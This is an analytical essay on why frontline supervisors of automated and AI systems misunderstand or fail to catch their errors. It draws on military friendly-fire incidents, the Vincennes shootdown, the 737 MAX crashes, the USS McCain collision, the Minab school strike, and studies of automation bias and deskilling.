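In the 2003 Iraq War, Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. On 23 March a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot responded by destroying the battery. No one was hurt. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

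A Patriot crew watches a display of radar tracks that the system can classify by itself as friendly, unknown or hostile. In automatic mode the system fires at threats unless someone stops it, and in semi-automatic mode a person has to give the order. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* says the batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was hit.

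Several groups knew of weaknesses in the system before the war. Testers had found that it could mistake an aircraft for a missile homing in on the radar, but the Army neither fixed this nor covered it in the operators' training. The equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in exercises. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" about why this had never led to a robust fix. Ding adds that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them.

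Army guidance from 2002 told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default because ballistic missiles leave very little time for a decision. Their training relied on rote drills, and the Patriot had a high reputation from the Gulf War despite its failure at Dhahran. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for 35 years, pointed out that much of its software came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere. Almost anything a radar detects at that altitude is hostile, and letting one missile through could kill millions, so Safeguard's designers had good reason to favour shooting. The Patriot inherited this bias but was used in airspace full of friendly aircraft. According to Breaking Defense, neither the operators nor the Army's leaders understood this.

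The F/A-18 was shot down after the Army had tried to give crews more control over firing. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept the computer in automatic mode so that it would keep tracking threats, but put the launchers on standby. When a false track of an incoming missile appeared, an officer told crews to "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that they should prepare to fire. This reconnected the launchers to the computer, which was still in automatic mode and fired. The officer had the authority to control the weapon and was trying to be careful, but did not know that the order would allow the computer to fire.

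It is less clear that better knowledge would have saved lives in the Tornado case. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the missile crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Ding argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. If so, knowledge of its weaknesses would have helped more when commanders were choosing the default mode than in the minute before the launch.

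### AEGIS and the Vincennes

The US Navy's AEGIS air-defence system can do much the same as the Army's Patriot, including firing without a human command. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army and Navy use these systems. The Army's guidance and training favoured relying on the machine. In the Navy, several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might not be working properly, but it also told sailors they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came back.

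On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The official inquiry concluded that AEGIS had supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might.

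Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes shootdown to argue that a military service can train its people to be sceptical of machines and still suffer a disaster. But the manual they quote dates from three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the crew had learned. It's also unclear whether the crew rejected the system's information or failed to read it properly.

The AEGIS display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, sailors had to compare readings taken at different times and subtract in their heads, on paper or on a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued for an indicator of climb and descent in the mid-1970s. He had served on ships with earlier versions of such a system, and he recalled ending up "literally screaming at my boss" about the indicator. At least one person at the supplier therefore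 knew of the weakness more than a decade before the shootdown.

Another possible explanation comes from a later reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer. The system may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who then asked about 4474 would have received correct information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. On this account, the crew trusted the computer but didn't know that track numbers could change without notice, so it would be misleading to call this algorithm aversion. Other explanations are that crew members mistook falling distance readings for altitude, or that stress led them to see the attack they expected. Four minutes passed between the aircraft's first appearance on the radar and the decision to fire.

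### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots are among the most thoroughly trained people who directly supervise machines, but training helps only with the systems it covers. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to the 737 MAX to help keep the aircraft stable and prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, and a faulty sensor could trigger it when nothing was wrong. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. A third flight narrowly avoided a crash.

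Pilots could override MCAS, but Kahn and colleagues write that Boeing had not communicated the change to pilots well. They suggest that this may have broken Boeing's own design principle that operating an aircraft should build on pilots' past training and experience. Boeing also traditionally treated the pilot as the final authority, whereas Airbus sets hard limits on what a pilot can make the aircraft do. A pilot used to Boeing aircraft would have had little reason to suspect that new software was working against the controls.

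Boeing had also misjudged how pilots would respond. Manufacturers rate the danger of a malfunction partly by what they assume the crew will do, so a fault can count as minor if they expect pilots to correct it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared Boeing's assumptions with the three flights and found that the pilots' responses "did not match" them on any flight. The Patriot Project Office had made the same kind of mistake when it assumed that nobody would run a battery for days.

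Telling pilots that MCAS existed might not have been enough, because a pilot also has to recognise a fault while it is happening. When ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched off and the aircraft lost the protection that normally overrode dangerous inputs. The pilots had experienced this mode of flight only in simulations. One of them kept pulling the nose up despite repeated stall warnings, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Kahn and colleagues attribute the crash to both human error and design, since a flurry of alarms made it extremely hard for the crew to work out what was happening.

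### The USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain made a sudden turn to port near Singapore and hit an oil tanker. Ten sailors died. The crew were steering with the touch screens of a computerised navigation system. The Navy had announced a contract with Northrop Grumman for the system in 2008.

About an hour before the collision, the commanding officer had switched the system to a backup mode that let crew at different stations take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled the power to which propeller. The commander had habitually used backup mode, partly because some of the automated functions had been hard to understand during sea trials, but this mode also removed built-in safeguards. The NTSB concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely.

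Investigators found that the crew had too little training on the system and that its technical documentation was poor. But the sailors knew a good deal about its faults. Operators told the Navy's investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to prevent accidental rudder movements, and ignored fault notices because the displays were hard to read. The Navy's specialists in how people use machines could have predicted some of these problems, but nobody had consulted them about the system.

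The Navy surveyed its ships' crews about the controls only after the collision. The crews "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical ones, which the Navy could have learned years earlier. At Dhahran, the project office could have sent users the figure they lacked, but in this case the crews already had much of the missing information and the Navy needed to hear it from them.

Neither kind of knowledge would have removed every cause of the collision. The ship was in one of the world's busiest waterways, its part of the fleet was understaffed, and the NTSB described the sailors on watch as "acutely fatigued". The controls can't be the whole explanation, because many other crews had trouble with the same kind of controls without a collision.

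### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children.

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. The legal publication Just Security notes that fragments found at the site match the Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to use. An unnamed US official quoted in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. But by early July the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Pentagon inquiry was still unpublished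 in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and had not appeared by 26 November.

Everything known about why the missile was aimed there therefore comes from journalists and their mostly anonymous sources. They broadly agree that the US military was working from old intelligence. The site had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the target records still described it that way. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed the change in 2019, but the analyst's note was missed and the relevant computer systems were not connected. KEYT, a television station, quoted an official as saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

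Reports differ on whether the people who approved the strike had any warning. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explained that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. But in July, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

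Both accounts could be true of different people. If the March account is right about the reviewers, they lacked a fact that someone else in the organisation had recorded seven years earlier. If CNN's sources are right, senior officials had the warning and chose speed, and more training in how the software worked would not have changed their decision.

The role of AI is also disputed. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence data and helps to plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September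 2026). Officials working on the preliminary inquiry also thought that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision.

Palantir's denial and Bloomberg's report could both be true, because a program can work as its makers intended and still recommend a target from an out-of-date database. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar view from former officials about the war as a whole. They said the AI-supported systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

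The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at once, and planners may have prepared some long before, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. But at that rate, commanders would have needed a large staff to compare old and recent satellite images of every site. A reviewer who knew Maven perfectly but had no recent image of Minab could still have approved the strike.

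### How much did the missing knowledge matter?

Investigators rarely study uneventful shifts, so researchers can't calculate from these accidents how much an operator's ignorance raises the risk of one. Patriot crews in 2003 who knew nothing about the software's origins may have been no more ignorant than crews whose batteries never fired at a friendly aircraft. To measure the effect, researchers would also need records of uneventful shifts and some evidence of what each crew knew.

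Hindsight adds to the problem, because once an aircraft has been shot down, an old complaint about a display looks like a clear warning, while the many complaints that came to nothing are overlooked. Evidence collected before the accident is more trustworthy. Congressional auditors interviewed people about the testing of AEGIS between September 1987 and March 1988, months before the Vincennes shootdown, although their report came out three weeks after it. They found many limitations in the tests, including that crews could work out roughly where a threat would come from, when it would come and what kind it would be.

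Dhahran gives the best reason to think that missing knowledge can cause deaths by itself. The crew had a remedy that took a minute and a half, and the data needed to show when to use it had been in Alabama for two weeks. No comparable fact stands out in the Minab reports or the McCain collision, and nobody can be sure which mistake the crew made in the Vincennes case.

### Where the gap begins

Two theories have dominated research on accidents with hazardous technology. *Normal accidents* theory holds that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that small faults will eventually combine in ways nobody can foresee or stop. It predicts that accidents like these will happen whatever the crew knows. The rival theory grew out of studies of *high-reliability organisations* such as the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. It holds that an organisation can run dangerous machines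 safely if it defers to experienced operators, learns from failures and puts safety first. Its followers would look for the cause in the crew's training and experience.

Ding objects that both theories start too late, after the military has begun to use the machine. By then a contractor has written the software, often over many years, and the most important choices are fixed. The US military has usually bought software by the *waterfall* method, in which officials write the requirements, the contractor designs and builds the system, and operators test it only near the end. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90% of the decisions that affect safety are made in the first stage, when the system is still a concept.

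Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways. The contractor builds controls that are hard to use under pressure, as on the Vincennes. Weaknesses stay hidden because the developers don't know how people will use the system, as at Dhahran. And when operators find a fault during late testing, correcting it costs too much, so the military fields the system and leaves the crew to cope with the fault. There could be very little contact under this method. Jaffe recalled that for AEGIS, the contractor sent its software requirements to the Navy, and the Navy came back for a single meeting of a few hours.

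Official inquiries may miss all this because, as Ding notes, military officers usually staff the boards and prefer not to implicate the senior officials who bought the equipment. The inquiry's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which had developed AEGIS. After the McCain collision the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held nobody responsible for the software.

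The argument works well for faults that someone had already noticed. The Patriot's trouble telling friend from foe had come up in exercises, so it was hardly the unforeseeable combination that normal-accidents theory describes. That theory fits the F/A-18 case better, because Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks, which would have been hard to discover during development. Poor training and tired crews, the usual concerns of high-reliability researchers, clearly mattered on the McCain.

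Ding is less convincing on Dhahran, which *Machine Failing* presents as an accident that the Army could not have prevented by improving its organisation or culture. The project office sent its warning four days before the Scud struck. The fault began in development, but the crew could have worked around it if one official had added "restart every few hours" to that warning.

The waterfall method can't explain on its own why one system killed people and another didn't, because the military used it to develop most of its software, including software that worked well for decades. Ding also allows that poor development can produce the causes proposed in both rival theories, complexity in one and badly prepared crews in the other. This is plausible, but it makes Ding's theory hard to refute, since almost any failure can be traced to some earlier design decision.

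Ding offers one success for comparison. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which builds programs in short cycles and tests them with users. The evacuation's 2,627 flights were more than the software could handle, and it began to fail. Within 12 hours the developers had made several repairs based on what the flight planners told them. But this was a single 17-day operation, and scheduling flights is a different task from deciding whether to fire at an aircraft. As the US military moves combat systems such as AEGIS to continuous development, researchers may be able to run a stronger test by comparing a system's accidents before and after its operators had a say in the design.

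## Why do frontline mental models differ from those of designers and managers?

People form their mental model of an AI tool from what they see of it. A designer has seen the specification and the test results, a manager sees monthly figures, and a frontline supervisor sees one case after another on a screen. Their mental models would differ even if everyone were attentive and well trained.

Norman's *Design as Communication* calls the designer's idea of how a product works the *designer's model* and the user's idea of it the *user's model*. The *system image* is everything the user can observe, including the manual and the help pages. The designer isn't there to correct misunderstandings, so the user has to learn how the product works from the system image. For the Allegheny call screeners, the system image was little more than a score from 1 to 20.

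Norman argues that products should give people reasons as well as methods. For example, when software greys out a menu command, the user can see that it is unavailable, but not why or how to make it available. People who lack an explanation tend to make one up, and it is often wrong.

Developers can also misjudge what workers need from a tool. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) analysed 1,524 incident reports and attributed as many as 83% of the incidents to a mismatch between the AI's traits and the workers' needs. A language model classified the incidents, and the reports don't cover cases where a mismatched tool did no harm.

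### Withheld information

Both the housing agency and Allegheny County kept details of their algorithms from the staff who used them, in Allegheny partly to prevent gaming. A contract can also keep such details from staff. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar child protection tool, notes that the full list of several hundred facts available to the model is public, but an agreement between the designers and the county keeps the shorter list of facts the model uses private. Workers therefore could not check in any public document whether a particular fact had affected a score.

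It is reasonable to fear that workers will game the scores, since the caseworkers who inflated foster children's CANS ratings knew exactly what a higher rating would do. But an honest worker could use the same knowledge to notice that a score depends on a mistaken entry. A county could tell staff which records affect the score but keep the exact weights secret. This would help honest workers a lot and be less useful to anyone trying to manipulate the score.

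Some organisations hide the output itself from frontline staff. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an algorithm to score benefit claimants for risk. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the British legal campaign group Foxglove, reports that the caseworkers who review the claims never see the scores and receive a random mix of high and low scorers. This keeps the scores from swaying them, but it also means that a caseworker who finds nothing wrong with a claim doesn't learn whether the algorithm had rated it as risky. Only someone who can match the scores with the caseworkers' findings can tell how good the algorithm is.

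Secrecy meant to keep information from the public can also keep it from staff. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that officials blacked out parts of an analysis to stop people from gaming the system. The published version therefore doesn't show which age groups the system was more likely to refer wrongly for a fraud check, information that would help anyone checking its referrals.

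### Training in recipes

The classic studies of what operators understand about automation come from aviation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied airline pilots' knowledge of the flight management system, a set of computers that can fly an aircraft along a route the pilots have entered. The system has many modes and sometimes changes mode by itself. For example, if a pilot selects a rate of climb that takes the airspeed outside the safe range, the system switches to another mode, and the rate of climb can change sharply without any command from the crew. *Mode confusion* occurs when a person believes a system is in one mode while it is in another, as happened on the USS John S. McCain.

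Sarter and Woods watched ten crews train for the Boeing 737-300 and found that the course taught "recipes" for particular tasks. They then tested 20 pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any given routine task, such as changing the route.

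Unusual situations were much harder for them. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle will push the throttles forward again after the pilot has pulled them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

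The pilots were describing what they would do, and in a real emergency some might have felt the throttles move and held them back, as two suggested doing when the researchers asked about the autothrottle. But the answers show how a person can operate a system well every day without being able to predict what it will do next. During the training sessions, some pilots could describe what the autothrottle does in a normal take-off but could not apply this to an aborted one. Psychologists call this *inert knowledge*. Some pilots were surprised by the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

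Mumaw (2000) similarly concluded from simulator studies, surveys and accident reports that pilots learn a limited set of procedures but have no underlying framework for reasoning about the automation. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US National Research Council, explains that memorising a sequence of commands lets someone repeat a familiar task, but a mental model of the system lets them work out what to do in a situation the training never covered, because they can try out an action mentally before taking it.

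Supervisors are there largely to handle such situations. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who run automated industrial plants, points out that written procedures can't cover every possibility, so employers expect operators to fill in the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

### Rare errors and missing outcomes

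In the simulator, the experienced pilots did markedly better than the trainees on only three tasks, so experience doesn't seem to make up fully for poor training. Sarter and Woods suggest that this is because situations that would expose a gap in pilots' understanding seldom arise, pilots can avoid modes they don't understand, and the displays give them little feedback about what the automation is doing. Bainbridge likewise argues that an operator's knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback on the results.

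People who supervise AI tools often see very few results. Suppose a supervisor handles 1,000 of a tool's outputs a month and later learns the true outcome of 50 of them, chosen at random. The tool's error rate then doubles from 2% to 4%.

| | Outcomes known per month | Expected known errors at 2% | Expected known errors at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 supervisors together | 5,000 | 100 | 200 |

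One more known error a month is too small a change for anybody to notice. Even when the tool is working normally, the supervisor will learn of two or more errors in about one month out of four. After the error rate doubles, there will still be two months out of five in which the supervisor learns of one error or none. A supervisor who kept careful count would probably see the change after a year, with about 24 known errors instead of 12. By then the tool would have produced about 240 more wrong outputs on that person's cases alone.

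Someone who collects the results of 100 such supervisors would clearly see the change within a month. With an error rate of 2%, the monthly total would nearly always fall between 80 and 120 errors, so a total of 200 could hardly be due to chance. People therefore learn how reliable a tool is by pooling outcomes, perhaps in an analytics team or at the provider, and a single supervisor could not learn as much alone, however diligent.

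Frontline staff, however, have the advantage in noticing problems with unusual cases. Suppose the tool begins to fail on scans of patients with a new kind of implant, adding five known errors a month. The pooled total rises from 100 to 105, well within its normal variation. But if all five patients attend the same clinic, the radiologist there may notice what they have in common, and may even see the problem on the scans before any outcome is known.

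Pooling also has a weakness that more data can't fix, because the cases with known outcomes are seldom a random sample. A child welfare agency, for instance, learns far more about the families it investigates than about those it doesn't. If the tool's worst mistakes are among the families nobody visited, an analyst with 5,000 outcomes will get a precise estimate that largely leaves those mistakes out.

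### Updates and drift

A supervisor's mental model can also become outdated. Drift can make a tool less accurate while its screen looks the same, and an engineer can change the software without telling the people who use it.

Sarter and Woods found a mild version of this problem when they surveyed pilots at one airline. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software, and each required pilots to enter some data in a different format. The 135 pilots who replied gave 54 reports of the computer rejecting what they typed. The message "Invalid Entry" didn't help them find the right format, and the delay sometimes contributed to an aircraft breaking its altitude limits. Only 15% of the airline's 737-300 pilots answered the survey, so it can't show how common the problem was.

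The pilots got an error message, but when a provider updates the model behind a risk score, staff may still see a number on the same scale, with nothing to suggest that its meaning has changed. Some of Allegheny's staff were still unaware of one such change years later.

### Rewards for agreeing

Accepting a tool's output usually takes less effort than rejecting it, as with Allegheny's override process for high scores. A supervisor with a long queue therefore has good reason to reject only the clearest mistakes. But a supervisor who stops questioning doubtful outputs learns less about the tool, because they no longer find out which doubts were justified.

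The same behaviour can mislead managers who take a low override rate as a sign that the tool is accurate. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless management was present. A manager who visited only during the day would have thought they were content with the automation. This is a single anecdote, which Bainbridge told to show how much operators value their own skill. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) cites a similar finding from more recent research on warehouses, where workers played "work games" that undermined the company's metrics while they appeared to comply.

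These examples show that people behave differently when they know what their managers are measuring. Researchers would have to test separately whether targets also change what people believe about a tool.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, which is what people assume about how work is or should be done, from *work as done*, which is what actually happens. A manager's picture of a job is work as imagined, but Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, points out that everyone imagines work, including their own. Someone who plans their own morning's tasks soon notices when the plan fails and adjusts it, while someone who plans other people's work, at another time and place, has few chances to notice. Hollnagel thinks such planners generally do their best, but with "incomplete, delayed and partly obsolete information".

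A hospital manager may assume that the radiologist studies each scan and forms an opinion before looking at the AI's marks. On a busy night, the radiologist may look at the marks first. The manager is unlikely to learn this from the finished report, which looks the same either way.

Reports also lose detail as they move up an organisation. Allegheny County's analytics team needed monthly totals to see the overall pattern. If a call screener discounted a high score because it counted a father who was in jail, those totals would show one more override but not the reason for it.

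Engineers have trouble getting this knowledge even when they look for it. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed a team of AI developers at a large fashion company for four years. The developers worked in a separate group and couldn't require store managers or supply chain staff to spend time with them. In the more successful of two projects compared in the study, it was clear whose job the task was, the task was central to that job, and different people did it in much the same way. None of this was true of the other project, so the developers struggled to find the right people and learn from them.

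Because the same developers worked on both projects, their skill or attitude is unlikely to explain the difference, although two projects in one company are a small sample. Narayanan and colleagues also mention earlier research in which experts had a motive to withhold what they knew, because they feared a machine would replace them. Some experts also can't put their knowledge into words.

### Loss of skill

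The causes described so far mostly affect what people know about the tool, but automation can also weaken their knowledge of the task. Bainbridge's paper is best known for explaining how this happens.

A designer who considers human operators unreliable tries to remove them from the system, but leaves them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These usually include monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost the skills needed to take over. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have learned those skills.

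Monitoring is a poor way to maintain mental models. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The operator is also checking a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

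*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary on military AI, repeats an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because frequent failures keep people attentive. But even if reliability makes supervisors less attentive, a tool that rarely fails may still cause less harm overall.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first year of an AI tool that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. The study covered 42 people, including doctors, physicists and administrators, in a hospital system with five sites. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

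With the tool, planning became 15% faster and staff said they felt more confident. After a few months, however, some began to worry. One specialist said "my intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Another remark was "I've no idea why the AI suggested it, but I accept it anyway." A manager who looked only at planning times would have missed these concerns.

These are people's impressions of their own skills. To measure a loss, the researchers would have had to test how well the clinicians planned without the tool before it arrived and again a year later. Ehsan and colleagues do cite research in which endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, became worse at working without AI after using it.

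Supervisors who lose task knowledge also understand the tool less well. When doctors learn outcomes late or never, they can judge the AI only by comparing its suggestions with what they would have done. As their own judgement weakens, or comes to resemble the tool's, they will agree with it more often and may think it has improved.

### When a different mental model is good enough

Supervisors often don't need to understand a product as fully as its designer does, although Norman maintained that users should ideally have the same model of it. According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, pilots don't need to know the finer details of the engineering, but they must know how the automation gets its information, what it controls and what targets it is trying to reach. The pilots who forgot to disconnect the autothrottle didn't meet this standard, because they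 didn't know what it would do below 64 knots.

How much a supervisor needs to understand also depends on whether anything has gone wrong. UC Irvine's *Mental models*, a page of teaching notes, distinguishes *functional* models, which suit everyday use, from *structural* models, which suit breakdowns and are difficult to acquire from use alone. A supervisor can work with a functional model for years and then suddenly need a structural one, so an organisation can't judge whether its staff know enough by watching them when the tool is working normally.

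An incomplete mental model is also different from a false one. A call screener who doesn't know how much each fact counts towards a score can still treat the score with caution. One who wrongly believes that the type of allegation has no effect may attribute a high score to something else and dismiss it. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, recommend comparing the two views of work without insisting that one is right and the other wrong. That is good advice about how people do their jobs, where the manager's version has no special claim to be correct, but it doesn't apply to beliefs about how a machine behaves, such as what an autothrottle does at 40 knots, because those can be factually wrong.

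Differences between people's mental models can be useful because they lead people to notice different errors. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 40% of a tool's wrong outputs. If they learned about the tool in the same way and miss the same outputs, 40% still get through. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% get through (0.4 × 0.4). Most real pairs would fall in between. In the child protection agency that *Better Together?* describes, the team that decided whether to investigate a family saw the algorithm's score, but the investigators had no access to the tool, so they could look at the family without expecting to find what the score predicted.

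Some safety researchers go further and see variety as a resource in itself. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their own solutions would work without it. Hollnagel similarly sees the gap between imagined and actual work as information about how to improve the work. Pfaff treats a military unit's knowledge as a property of the whole system of people and tools, and as more than the sum of what each person knows.

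But the Patriot's failure at Dhahran showed that knowledge held somewhere in the system is of little use to a person who can't access it.

Different mental models are most useful when people know that they differ, and why. The designers of Allegheny's tool meant its two-year prediction to complement the call screeners' focus on immediate safety. But according to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), the staff were unsure how to combine the two. A screener who didn't understand the designers' plan could easily see a high score for a child in no immediate danger as a mistake rather than a warning about the next two years.

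## Can frontline supervisors tell when the AI is wrong?

A frontline supervisor who doesn't fully understand a tool may still catch its mistakes by judging each case well. A doctor can reject a wrong output just by seeing that it doesn't fit the patient. Noticing that the tool has become unreliable is a different ability, because the doctor has to keep track of many cases and work out that the tool, rather than their own judgement, is at fault.

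Supervisors reject some wrong outputs, especially when they have information about the case from outside the tool. There is much less evidence that they notice when a tool gets worse.

### A tool that got worse every ten cases

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested both abilities with 48 people: 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each person classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal and saw suggestions from an AI tool that the researchers described as 96% accurate. The researchers had edited the suggestions by hand so that the tool was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an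 extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block of ten and 58% in the last. The tool alone would have scored 90% in the first block, so the people checking it made the results worse. In the other three blocks, participants did better than the tool but worse than people working without its advice. In every block, then, the person and the tool together did worse than whichever would have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average across 106 experiments.

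Every suggestion in the last block was wrong, so the share of correct answers there is also the hit rate, the share of wrong suggestions that participants rejected. That rate was 58%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Few of them realised that the tool had become less reliable. Afterwards only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it, and 18 (37.5%) did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the tool fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Two researchers classified the written answers and at first agreed only moderately, so the exact shares are uncertain.

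### Why confidence fell when accuracy did not

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the tool's suggestion. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, but the participants became less confident in those answers. Their confidence had clearly dropped by the third block, whereas their trust in the tool had clearly dropped only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the tool.

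Some arithmetic shows why this would be a natural mistake. Suppose a physician classifies 75% of recordings correctly without help, and the physician's errors are unrelated to the tool's.

| Block | Tool's correct suggestions, out of 10 | Normal sounds it called abnormal | Abnormal sounds it called normal | Expected disagreements with the physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
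| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

If the tool were 96% accurate, it and the physician would disagree on about 27% of recordings. When they did, the tool would be eight times as likely to be right (0.96 × 0.25 against 0.04 × 0.75). It is therefore reasonable for a physician who believes the 96% figure to defer to the tool. As the tool gets worse, they disagree more often, and a physician who still believes the figure will conclude that their own hearing or judgement is failing.

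A physician who counted the disagreements could have discovered the problem, but only late. If the tool were 96% accurate, five or more disagreements in ten would happen by chance about one time in ten. Seven or more would happen less than one time in a hundred, but this physician could expect that many only in the last block.

Tiredness could also explain the loss of confidence, since everyone went through the blocks in the same order and there was no comparison group whose tool stayed reliable. The mismatched sounds and pictures can't fully explain the loss, because confidence had already fallen before they appeared.

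### Judging the case first

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this *cognitive forcing* because it makes them examine the evidence and form a view, which the machine's advice can then update. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help physicians detect and override the machine's errors.

Judging first did not improve performance overall. In the last block, the physicians who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the tool's suggestion from the start. Individual scores varied so widely that this gap between two groups of 24 could be chance, although the groups' scores changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks. Judging first also didn't help physicians notice the decline. Even when asked directly, only a third of those who judged first reported it,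 compared with 42% of the others.

The physicians who answered before seeing the tool's output knew when its answer differed from theirs. But in the last block, anyone who changed an answer to match the tool replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Committing to an answer first lets a supervisor compare it with the tool's output, but the comparison doesn't show which is right.

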